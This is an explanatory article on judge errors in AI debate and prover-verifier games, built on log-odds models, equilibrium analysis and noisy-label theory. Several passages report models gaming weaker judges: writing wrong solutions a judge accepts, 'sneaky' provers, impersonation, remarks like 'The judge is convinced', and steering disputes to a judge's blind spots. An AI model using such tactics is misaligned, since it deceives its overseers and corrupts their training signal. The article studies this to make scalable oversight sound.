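# Truth-Correlated and Truth-Independent Judge Errors in AI Debate and Prover–Verifier Games

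## How do debate and prover–verifier games use a judge?

In AI safety debate, two AI systems argue over a question and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which one has won. In a prover–verifier game, one system (the prover) tries to convince a checker (the verifier) that its answer is correct. Researchers classify both as methods of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems whose abilities exceed those of their supervisors. Like the judge in a debate, the verifier is weaker than the system it evaluates, and its verdict determines that system's reward. Training therefore teaches a system to convince its judge, and whether it also teaches the system to tell the truth depends on the judge's mistakes.

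### Why train against a weaker judge?

Developers commonly refine language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works while people can recognise a good response. The *Writeup* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019 compares the case where people can't to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers.

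A stronger judge would remedy this, but may not exist for the most capable systems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that people may be unable to check even a superhuman system's justification for its own behaviour. A model judge can also be weaker than the system it judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to use an older model to judge a newer one. They simulated this by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. When no opponent criticised the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted.

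In debate, the judge gets help from a system as capable as the one being judged. A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a superhuman program's move is good. But a second copy of the program can play against the first until the game ends, and then the novice only has to count the score.

### The rules of debate

That comparison comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate method. Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer; the answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and names a winner. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The judge's instructions can be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

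"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. Because the judge's opinion swings back and forth during the debate, it should end when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, not as soon as the judge feels sure.

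This short exchange leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. Irving and his co-authors accept this omission because strong debaters choose the arguments most likely to win. If Alice's best objection fails, that is evidence that her weaker ones would have failed too.

Debate can help a judge check a claim that would take too long to check alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge can test for primality. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number. In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished answer in a reasonable time (polynomial time) can handle the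 class of problems called NP. Debate with perfect play lets the same judge handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, which researchers believe is much larger.

However, the theorem assumes that the judge carries out its small checks without error, which people and language models don't always do. Debate shares this assumption with the older theory of interactive proofs, where the verifier is an algorithm that executes every check exactly (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

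### Equilibrium and honesty

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes debate as a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. The game has two phases. The debaters first pick their answers simultaneously and then argue. If both argue as well as they can, each pair of answers has a definite expected result, so one can replace the argument phase with that result and study the choice of answers on its own. Choosing the speaking order at random makes this remaining game symmetric, so neither debater starts with an advantage.

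In a made-up example, a question has one true answer and one false one. The judge picks the true answer 70% of the time when the debaters disagree, and picks either debater with equal probability when they agree. Alice's chances of winning are as follows.

| | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives the true answer** | 50% | 70% |
| **Alice gives the false answer** | 30% | 50% |

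Bob wins whenever Alice does not. (Their chances of winning add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing how to play it.) A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose both debaters give the true answer. If Alice switches to the false one, Alice's chance of winning drops from 50% to 30%, and the same holds for Bob. This is an honest equilibrium, in which each player gives the true answer and none gains by switching to a false one. Two false answers do not form an equilibrium here, because either debater could raise its chance to 70% by switching to the true answer.

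The judge in this example errs in 30% of disagreements, yet two well-trained debaters would both give the true answer every time. If the judge's accuracy in disagreements fell from 70% to 40%, a debater who switched to the false answer while the other kept to the true one would raise their chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Debaters would then learn to give the false answer, because the only equilibrium would be for both to give it.

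Debate was founded on the hope that that number falls on the right side of one half. Irving, Christiano and Amodei express this hope as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent under attack, whereas the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can see. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and not for others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, not just in one, and that ordinary training finds such an equilibrium and stays there.

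### Games with a prover or a critic

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game with a single persuader. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and earns a reward for being right. The more powerful prover earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The trained prover sends the coordinates of a blue plus sign if there is one, and otherwise those of the most plausible-looking patch. The verifier looks at that spot and rejects it if the plus sign isn't there.

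The verifier checks what the prover sends, so it never has to trust the prover. It succeeds if it has two properties taken from interactive proofs. It is complete if some prover can always convince it of "yes" when that is the correct answer, and sound if no prover can convince it of "yes" when the correct answer is "no". Unlike debate, this game is not zero-sum, because the players' goals align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

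Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. They prompted one large model to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and as a "sneaky" prover for solutions that were incorrect and convincing. Between rounds they trained a smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. This training requires problems with known answers. In debate as Irving and his co-authors conceived it, the judge has no answer key, because the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

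Training for checkable solutions also lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model that Kirchner's team trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid this loss by splitting the work. A fixed solver finds the answer, and the prover only translates the solution into a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

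Proposer–critic debate lies between the two designs. It has two speakers, as in debate, but only one offers a solution, and the judge decides whether that solution is correct. Kenton et al. ask the judge for eight independent votes. The proposer receives a reward equal to r, the fraction of votes that favour the solution, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six votes favour the solution, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Each vote to reject therefore raises the critic's reward, even when the solution is correct.

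*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser version of debate in which the critic assesses the proposer's answer and may agree with it, so both can win or both can lose.

### What an experiment can measure

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie, and training can favour or discourage honesty. Most experiments instead assign the sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had one language model accuse the real culprit in a detective story and another accuse an innocent suspect, and asked 369 people who was guilty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement about a scientific or technological development and the other a false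 one. Debaters with assigned sides cannot choose between truth and falsehood, so these experiments measure the judge's accuracy.

The judge's accuracy can still be evidence about the debaters' incentives, but only if the dishonest debater lies about as well as possible. The first debate experiment came close to meeting that condition. Irving, Christiano and Amodei trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one truthfully and one not, and took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. A search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels for both sides, so the liar's losses are unlikely to be due only to poor play. An experiment that simply instructs a language model to defend the wrong suspect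 doesn't rule out that explanation.

Experiments also differ in when the debaters speak. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first one's statement before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write each round without seeing the other's statement for that round. The digit experiment was sequential, and the honest debater won 90.4% of the games in which it moved second and 87.4% of those in which it moved first. The judge saw only the finished set of pixels, not the order in which they appeared, so the difference came from the advantage of moving last and not from a judge's preference for either position. When debaters give speeches, the judge may also favor a position in the transcript, which can add a separate effect.

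Barnes's team worried about both first- and last-mover advantages, so they had their debaters move at the same time. Carro and her colleagues did the same, citing earlier evidence that sequential debate can favour the second speaker. Simultaneous writing does not entirely rule out order effects, because the judge still has to read one speech first.

How the verdict is used matters as much as the debate's format. Kenton's group feed each verdict back into the model, which then becomes more likely to argue in whatever way has just won. Carro's and Elasky's studies involve no training, and the debate only helps a judge decide, although Elasky and his co-authors chose their task because a better verdict could later serve as a better reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate for training, after which users can take the model's answer without running a debate. If a judge makes the same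 mistake often enough during training, it shapes every later answer instead of spoiling a single decision.

### The trouble with human judges

The 2018 proposal lists as a concern that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) focus on the human judge. People have cognitive and ethical biases, such as confirmation bias and favouritism towards their own group, which debate could reduce or amplify. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust may come out unbiased, because an honest debater can point the bias out, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias will reward the debater who supplies it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves a judge's verdicts above some threshold of ability and makes them worse below it. They call this an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold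 people fall on.

In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who judged the liar the winner. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not realize this and so never corrected the mistake. Human judgement is still a concern. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues put biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI.

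An invented debate shows two different ways a judge can fail. The question is why Europe is warmer in July than in January. Alice correctly answers that it is because the Earth's axis is tilted. Bob says it is because the Earth is closer to the Sun in July, which is false, since the Earth is closest in early January.

The first judge knows no astronomy and tends to favor whoever speaks first. Bob speaks first and correctly explains that the Earth's orbit is not a perfect circle. Alice replies that Australia has its summer in January. Both arguments sound reasonable to the judge, who picks Bob because he spoke first. If Alice had spoken first, the judge would have picked her. This error is truth-independent because its direction doesn't depend on which answer is true.

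The second judge has no preference about order but believes that summer comes when the Earth is near the Sun. This time Alice opens and immediately mentions Australia. Bob answers that the southern oceans delay the warming there by half a year. His claim is false, but it lets the judge keep the original belief, and Bob wins. This error is truth-correlated because it favours one particular false answer, and Bob would have won with that answer in either order. If a coin decided who opened, a debater before the first judge would be equally likely to win with the true or the false answer. Before the second judge, Alice would do better to blame the distance too, because agreeing with Bob would give her an even chance of winning.

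## What makes a judge's error independent of the truth or correlated with it?

One judge in the summer debate picked Bob because he spoke first, and the other picked him because of what he said. In practice, both influences and several more act on the same judge. We need a way to add up these influences to tell them apart.

### A judge's leaning in log-odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A judge who picks the true side three times out of four has odds of 3 to 1 of picking it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, here about 1.1. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +1 means 73% and +2 means 88%, while −1 and −2 mean 27% and 12%. Because log-odds can be any number, adding more influences never produces a probability above 100%.

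Probability theory gives another reason to add influences on this scale. Kovařík and Carey consider a debate in which every argument is an independent piece of evidence. A judge who follows Bayes' rule then starts from some log-odds and moves them by a fixed amount for each argument, depending on how much more likely that evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Real judges are less orderly, but a sum of the same form makes a usable model of them. For a debate between one true and one false answer, it is

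log-odds of picking the true side = d + b·s + λ·L − c + noise.

Here d is the truth signal, the part of the judge's leaning that comes from the better case for the true answer. The order bias is b, and s is +1 if the true side speaks first and −1 if it speaks second. A judge who prefers the last speaker has a negative b. L is the length of the true side's speech minus the length of the other, and λ is the weight the judge gives to length. The term c is a pull towards the false answer on this question, whoever defends it. The noise changes from debate to debate and averages to zero.

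Suppose Alice's case for the tilted axis adds d = 0.8 to her score. The judge favours the first speaker by b = 0.5, and Alice speaks second. Her speech is 100 words shorter than Bob's, which subtracts 0.2. The judge also vaguely remembers that summer comes when the Earth is near the Sun, so c = 0.6. Without the noise, the sum is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.5, and Alice wins 38% of the time. Speaking first would raise that to 62%, and also matching Bob's length would raise it to 67%, but the judge's misconception would still subtract 0.6.

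The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the order bias and the truth signal from data. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, people chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or 0.53 and −0.36 in log-odds. Half the gap between these, 0.45, is the order bias. Their midpoint, 0.08, is the truth signal minus any bias towards the innocent suspect. At face value, speaking order mattered about five times as much as being right. But there were only four stories, and within each story the same side always spoke first, so some of the gap may come from two stories being easier than the other two.

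The midpoint estimates d − c rather than d. Verdicts on a single question cannot separate the two, because a weak case for the truth and a strong prejudice against it have the same effect on the total. Separating them requires further comparisons, for instance between judges who hold different beliefs.

### Noise, features and content

Random noise includes misread sentences, lapses of attention and, for a language model, randomness in generating its verdict. It makes a judge less reliable but does not by itself make a false answer more likely to win than a true one. A judge whose log-odds of a correct verdict would be 0.5 without noise is 62% accurate. If noise adds 2 to the log-odds in half of the debates and subtracts 2 in the other half, accuracy becomes 92% and 18%, or 55% on average. Larger swings bring the average closer to 50%, but it stays above 50% as long as the sum of the other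 terms is positive and the noise is equally likely to go either way.

Other errors come from features that either side's argument could have, such as early placement, greater length, technical jargon or a confident tone. To test such features, Liu's team took a finished debate and rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of one side only, sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect. Their statistical model, which resembles the sum above, predicts the log-odds of choosing side A from a variable that equals +1 if A has the rewritten speeches, −1 if B has them, and 0 if neither does. The variable's coefficient therefore measures the effect of the style rather than the effect of the truth. The separation isn't perfect, because the wordier versions also contained another supporting reason, so a judge who preferred them may have been responding to substance.

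Model judges have similar weaknesses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares several on LLMBar, a collection of paired responses for testing such judges. Changing the order of the responses flipped 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12–15% from MiniMax's models. The bias from adding a fixed string of harmless padding fell from 55% to roughly 13%. The direction of order bias also varies. Liu's participants favoured the first speaker, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports a significant bias towards the second debater when the two speak in turn.

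Errors caused by an answer's content stay with that answer wherever it appears and however its defender phrases it. Carro and colleagues designed their questions around such errors. Each of their ten topics has a general belief that makes many specific claims more or less credible. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will more readily believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. One mistaken belief can therefore make c positive on many related questions. If the belief is true, c is negative and the judge's prejudice helps the honest side.

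In the Bayesian version of the model, c can be read as the error in the judge's starting belief. Kovařík and Carey suggest representing a biased judge this way. Since arguments only add to or subtract from the starting belief, a judge who begins 0.6 too low also ends 0.6 too low, given the same arguments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as having neutral prior beliefs and not knowing which side an untrusted model favours. Neutral priors would remove the biases that favour the truth along with those that oppose it. For example, a judge who knows some astronomy is not neutral about why summers are warm, and that knowledge helps them judge the question correctly.

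### Independent at which level?

Whether a judge's error is independent of the truth depends on what one averages over. For example, suppose two judges each have a truth signal of 0.5. One leans by 1.0 towards the first speaker. The other is unaffected by speaking order but leans by 1.0 towards the simpler explanation, which is right on half of the questions.

| | When the leaning helps the true side | When it helps the false side | Average |
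|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge who favours the first speaker** | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| **Judge who favours the simpler answer** | 82% | 38% | 60% |

Across all questions, the two judges are equally accurate and neither bias is correlated with the truth, but they differ on individual questions. For the judge who favours one place in the speaking order, tossing a coin for the order gives the true side that place half the time, so the true side has a 60% chance of winning on every question. Randomising the order doesn't change which answer is simpler. When the truth is complicated, the judge who prefers simplicity therefore has a 38% chance of picking it, however many times the debate is repeated.

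A debater can exploit this without knowing the truth. Suppose one debater always gives the true answer and its opponent always gives the simpler one. On half of the questions they agree and have even chances. On the rest, the simpler answer wins 62% of the time. Giving the simpler answer therefore wins 56% of debates, even though the judge's errors are unrelated to truth on average. Independence on each question is a stronger property than independence on average, and it's the one that matters to a debater choosing what to say about a given question.

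Even a judge with no preference for simple answers can be biased against the truth on one class of questions. Kovařík and Carey call some questions unfair because one side needs more arguments than the other. For example, a debate might ask whether ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, are all on. All ten are on, but each debater may reveal only five. The honest debater shows five switches that are on, and the liar talks about something else. The judge now gives "yes" a probability of one in 32, the chance that the five unseen switches are all on. If one switch were off, the honest debater could settle the question by showing it. The limit of five therefore works against the truth whenever the true answer is "yes", even though it is the same for both debaters. The judge calculates correctly from the switches it has seen, but it overlooks that a debater arguing for "no" would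 have shown a switch that was off if there were one.

Independence on each question can also disappear when the debaters change, even if the judge stays the same. The weight λ is a property of the judge, but the debaters determine the length difference L. If neither debater has learned that the judge favors length, L may vary at random, and the bias then acts like noise. After training, both might write up to the word limit, which makes L zero and removes the bias's effect. But if there is no tight limit and invented detail is easier to produce than accurate detail, the false side's speeches might run 400 words longer on nearly every question. At 0.2 per hundred words, the bias then shifts the judgment by 0.8 against the true side, which cancels the whole truth signal in the summer example.

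A judge's tolerance of bad reasoning is even more likely to correlate with the truth, by favoring the false answer. Either debater may use fallacies, and Liu et al. gave them to both, but the debater defending the true answer needs them less.

An experiment with assigned sides and untrained debaters can miss this kind of change. Carro's group acknowledge that their fixed statements test average-case robustness, not robustness to the worst claims an adversary could find. Training studies come closer to detecting it. Kenton and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the solutions fell during training, even with a critic present. More random errors could also lower this correlation, but the solutions suggest that the model was learning to sway the judge. Without a critic, it learned to impersonate others and to add remarks such as "The judge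 is convinced." Such a remark could also appear in a correct solution, but it can help a wrong one more.

### The comparison with mislabelled data

Machine learning has an older theory of unreliable judges, in which the judge is whoever labels the training data. Debate is comparable because it can also be used to label answers, as Elasky and colleagues do.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) uses the example of a customs official learning to recognise smugglers from past inspections, in which inspectors occasionally overlooked a smuggler's stash or wrongly accused an ordinary traveller. Suppose each label is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the others. The correct rule then disagrees with the labels at rate η, while a rule that is wrong about a fraction e of travellers disagrees at rate η + e(1 − 2η). If 30% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule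 disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that errs on a tenth of travellers disagrees with 34%. The noise shrinks the gap from ten points to four, but the correct rule still disagrees with the fewest labels, so one can find it with enough examples. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that, for the simple count of mistakes, symmetric noise only rescales and shifts the score.

A debate judge who errs in 30% of disagreements likewise shrinks the true answer's lead from 100 percentage points to 40, the same factor of 1 − 2η. The true answer still leads, but if the error rate η exceeds ½, the lead reverses and the labels become evidence for the opposite of the right rule.

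Verifiers often accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) allows for this by giving each class its own error rate, provided that the two rates add up to less than one. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones. If 20 out of 100 solutions are right, it accepts 18 right ones and 32 wrong ones, or half in total. A learner that trusts these labels will therefore call a solution right once its probability of being right exceeds 20%, instead of 50%. The paper corrects this by reweighting the penalties for mistakes according to the two error rates. On an artificial dataset, its methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

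The pull c corresponds to instance-dependent noise, the term *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) and other work use when the chance of a wrong label varies from example to example. An overall error rate can then be misleading. A judge who errs in 22% of debates on four fifths of questions and 62% of debates on the remaining fifth has an overall error rate of 30%, like the judge above, but rewards the false answer on that fifth. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the reweighting to error rates that differ by example. Applying it to debate would require knowing how likely the judge is to be wrong on each question, which is hard to find out without an answer key.

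Comparing a debate judge to a noisy labeller also fails for a more basic reason, which is that debaters can exploit the judge's errors. Angluin and Laird say that their model suits a setting where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one labels them, so the examples are not selected to exploit the labeller's errors. Debaters choose both their answers and their arguments, and training rewards choices that lead the judge to err in their favour. Even a judge who errs on only one ordinary question in a hundred is at risk if debaters can steer every dispute towards that question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's assigned personality, such as a taste for vigilante justice, over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. The questions were subjective, so these choices were not lies, but they show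 debaters adapting to the judge in a way that Angluin and Laird's model does not cover.

Angluin and Laird contrast their random errors with Leslie Valiant's earlier malicious model, in which an adversary occasionally picks both an example and its label. Learning tolerates far fewer errors of this kind. For a very wide range of problems, it becomes impossible once the adversary's share of the examples reaches the error rate considered acceptable in the final rule. A debater is weaker than this adversary because it cannot dictate the verdict, but stronger because it can look for the judge's weaknesses in every debate rather than in a fixed share of them. Neither theory therefore determines how many errors a debate can tolerate.

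In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the learner produces the examples. They trained language models on sums of decimal numbers and corrupted the automatic checker that rewarded the answers. When the checker's errors were random, its error rates stayed constant, and moderate rates only slowed learning. According to earlier theory, learning can succeed in this case whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This is equivalent to the condition from Natarajan's group that the two error rates sum to less than one.

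A checker that accepted any answer close enough to the right one did not follow this pattern. The models learned to give answers in the accepted range, and by about the fiftieth training step the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Accuracy then levelled off below that reached with a perfect checker. Egashira's team also tried removing half of the accepted range, leaving only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained on it ended up worse, probably because it pushed all their mistakes in one direction.

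## Which errors leave honesty the best strategy in a debate?

Egashira and colleagues trained models with a faulty checker and no opponent, but a debater's reward depends on its opponent's answer as well as its own. A judge's errors therefore make lying worthwhile only if a lie earns more reward than the truth against what the other debater is likely to say. When a question has two possible answers, this game is small enough to solve by hand.

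### Choosing an answer as a game

Kovařík and Carey start from a set of possible worlds. The debaters know which one is real, while the judge only has a probability for each. A function τ measures how far an answer is from the truth. If the question is where to have dinner, τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be with each restaurant. If only one answer is right, τ can be 0 for that answer and 1 for every other. One easy test, such as comparing two menus, follows the arguments. One debater then receives a payoff between −1 and 1, and the other receives the negative of it. The answer from the debater with the higher payoff becomes the result of the debate, and its τ value is the debate error.

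In their terms, a debate is truth-promoting if this error is zero in every Nash equilibrium. An honest equilibrium is therefore not enough if a dishonest one also exists. They also define one version that tolerates errors up to some ε and another that limits only the average error over possible worlds. The payoffs must sum to zero because debaters who both gain when both answers look good may tacitly agree not to expose each other.

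A player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so each pair of answers has a definite expected result. Let v(x, y) be Alice's expected payoff when she answers x and Bob answers y. A coin decides who speaks first, and the judge's decision doesn't depend on which debater is which, so v(x, y) is the average of what x earns against y when it comes first and when it comes second. If Alice and Bob exchange answers, Bob's expected payoff is that same average. Alice's payoff is always the negative of Bob's, so v(y, x) = −v(x, y). Setting y equal to x gives v(x, x) = 0, so two debaters who give the same answer each have an expected payoff of zero.

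This makes the choice of answers a symmetric game. The coin alone wouldn't make it symmetric, because if the judge had come to trust Alice more than Bob, Alice would have an advantage in either speaking order.

### The payoff table

Let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, and let p be the chance that the true answer beats the false one, averaged over the two speaking orders. Telling the truth against a liar then has an expected payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. This formula generalizes the earlier 70% example, using Alice's payoffs instead of her chances of winning.

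| | Bob gives the true answer | Bob gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice gives the true answer** | 0 | 2p − 1 |
| **Alice gives the false answer** | 1 − 2p | 0 |

In both columns, telling the truth scores 2p − 1 more than lying. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does better whatever the opponent does, exactly when p is greater than ½. When p is below ½, lying is dominant. At ½, every entry in the table is zero, so two honest debaters and two liars are both in equilibrium, and the debate is not truth-promoting.

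*Confirmation bias* states the same requirement in words, that truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. The table shows that any advantage above zero is enough. The truth's margin on a question is 2p − 1.

### Random flips and a steady pull

Suppose the judge reaches a verdict and then, with probability e, reports the opposite by accident. The true answer now wins if the judge favoured it and didn't slip, or favoured the lie and did:

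new p = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and so new margin = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1).

Suppose the truth would win 80% of disagreements (p = 0.8), but random errors flip 20% of verdicts (e = 0.2). The truth then wins 68% of disagreements, and its margin over falsehood falls from 0.6 to 0.36. As with mislabelled data, the margin changes sign only if e exceeds ½.

When random errors come from several sources, their effects on the margin multiply. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If the model mispredicts the human's verdict in a random tenth of debates, the margin is multiplied by another 0.8, which reduces it to 0.29.

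The formula requires that slips be equally likely after either verdict. If a judge with p = 0.8 randomly misreports 40% of its verdicts for the truth and none of its verdicts for the lie, every slip favors the lie, and the truth wins only 48% of the time.

A pull towards the false answer works differently because it subtracts from the truth signal. In the log-odds model, ignoring order and length, the true side's log-odds are d − c, where d is the truth signal and c is the pull. They are positive, and p is above ½, exactly when d is greater than c. In the summer debate, the case for the tilted axis had d = 0.8.

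| Pull towards the false answer (c) | Chance that the truth wins (p) | Margin | Margin if 20% of verdicts flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | +0.38 | +0.23 |
| 0.6 | 55% | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| 1.0 | 45% | −0.10 | −0.06 |

Random flips shrink every margin between honesty and lying but reverse none of them. So if a judge's bias is strong enough to make lying the better choice, adding random flips reduces the advantage of lying but doesn't eliminate it.

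### Two judges who are right 80% of the time

Suppose a steady judge has p = 0.8 on every question, while a patchy judge has p = 0.95 on four fifths of questions and p = 0.2 on the rest. The patchy judge's average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so both judges would get the same score in an experiment with assigned sides.

Debaters who know the steady judge answer every question truthfully, because the margin is +0.6 on all of them. Debaters who know the patchy judge tell the truth where the margin is +0.9 and lie on the fifth of questions where it is −0.6. Average accuracy therefore does not determine whether debate leads to honest answers. Even a judge who is right only 55% of the time on every question would make honesty the dominant strategy throughout, and so would lead to more honest answers than the patchy judge.

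Whether debaters lie depends on how well they can recognise the bad fifth. A debater that cannot tell the questions apart faces an average margin of +0.6 and does best by always telling the truth. If it learns to flag suspicious questions, lying on those is the better strategy once more than 60% of them belong to the bad fifth, because the truth's average chance of winning across them is then below ½. Flagging at random would give 20%, so the debater must know the judge's weakness fairly well, but not perfectly. Training can teach it this without anyone intending it, as happened with the unopposed model of Kenton and colleagues. Adding an opponent reduced the problem.

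Debaters can also, as Voudouris (2026) warns in his talk abstract *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, steer a dispute towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge errs independently on only 1% of small factual questions, and debaters can make a dispute depend on any of 100 such questions. Then 63% of disputes will include at least one question that the judge would get wrong.

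*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) therefore distinguishes the questions people ordinarily receive from those that reach the judge after the debaters have learned to play well. A judge can do well on ordinary questions and still fail on the ones trained debaters choose.

Irving proposes building the judge's errors into the game. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on any set of up to a fraction ε of the questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement survives every such set of errors. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check the value of ε without true answers to compare against. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debate stops making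 progress on the task and then lower it slightly. That would set ε to roughly the highest error rate the method can tolerate, which may be lower than the judge's real error rate.

### More than two answers

When several false answers are available, the truth has to beat each of them. Even if it does, honesty may no longer be dominant, because if Bob tells a weak lie, Alice might beat it more often with a clever lie than with the truth. But the only equilibrium is still for both debaters to tell the truth. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy must at least break even against every opponent, and a strategy that ever lies loses on average to one that never lies.

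If one lie beats the truth more than half the time, always being honest is not an equilibrium, though always lying may not be one either. Suppose the truth beats lie B, lie B beats lie A, and lie A beats the truth, each 60% of the time. As in rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to choose each answer a third of the time. Two thirds of their answers are then false, even though only one of the two lies beats the truth.

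In their digit experiment, Irving and colleagues played a game for each of the nine false digits. They counted the honest debater as winning on an image only if it won all nine games, which it did on 88.9% of images. When the judge saw randomly chosen pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest debater couldn't point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

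The liar also had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, and with four pixels instead of six, the honest player's win rate when moving first fell from 83.8% to 51.0%. The two-answer table assumes this commitment, because a liar who can change its answer is defending several false answers at once.

Kovařík and Carey prove which numerical answers are optimal in their "feature debate", of which the ten switches were an example. The judge forms an estimate from the facts the debaters reveal, and a debater scores lower the further its answer is from that estimate. Skilled debaters push the estimate in opposite directions, so it ends at one of two values depending on who speaks last. If the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those two values and everything between them.

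Suppose the two values are 0.3 and 0.5 and the truth is 0.6. A debater who answers 0.6 loses 0.1 on average to any answer from 0.3 to 0.5, because the debate ends before the judge has seen enough to reach 0.6. If the speaking order were fixed instead of random, the second debater would do best by choosing 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability.

### How well the debaters argue

The payoff table assumes that both debaters argue as well as possible. Suppose instead that Alice is more eloquent, which adds 1.0 to her log-odds whatever she defends. With a truth signal of 0.8, she beats an honest Bob 55% of the time by lying, but she would win 73% of the time by agreeing with him, so honesty is still her best choice. It is also still Bob's best choice. An advantage that belongs to a debater rather than to an answer does not change which answer is best to defend. To judge whether lying helps a debater,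 one therefore has to compare her win rate when lying with her win rate when telling the truth.

Greater skill is dangerous when it helps a false answer more than a true one. Irving and colleagues note that if one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to lie in ways the weaker one cannot refute. They suggest using the same model for both debaters. They also expect a debater who is behind to take risks, as Go players do when they start a large fight, because a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one. The debater might search for an unusual but valid argument, or try to mislead the judge. Graded scores instead of wins and losses could discourage moves that make the expected result worse, but they would be harder for the judge to assign.

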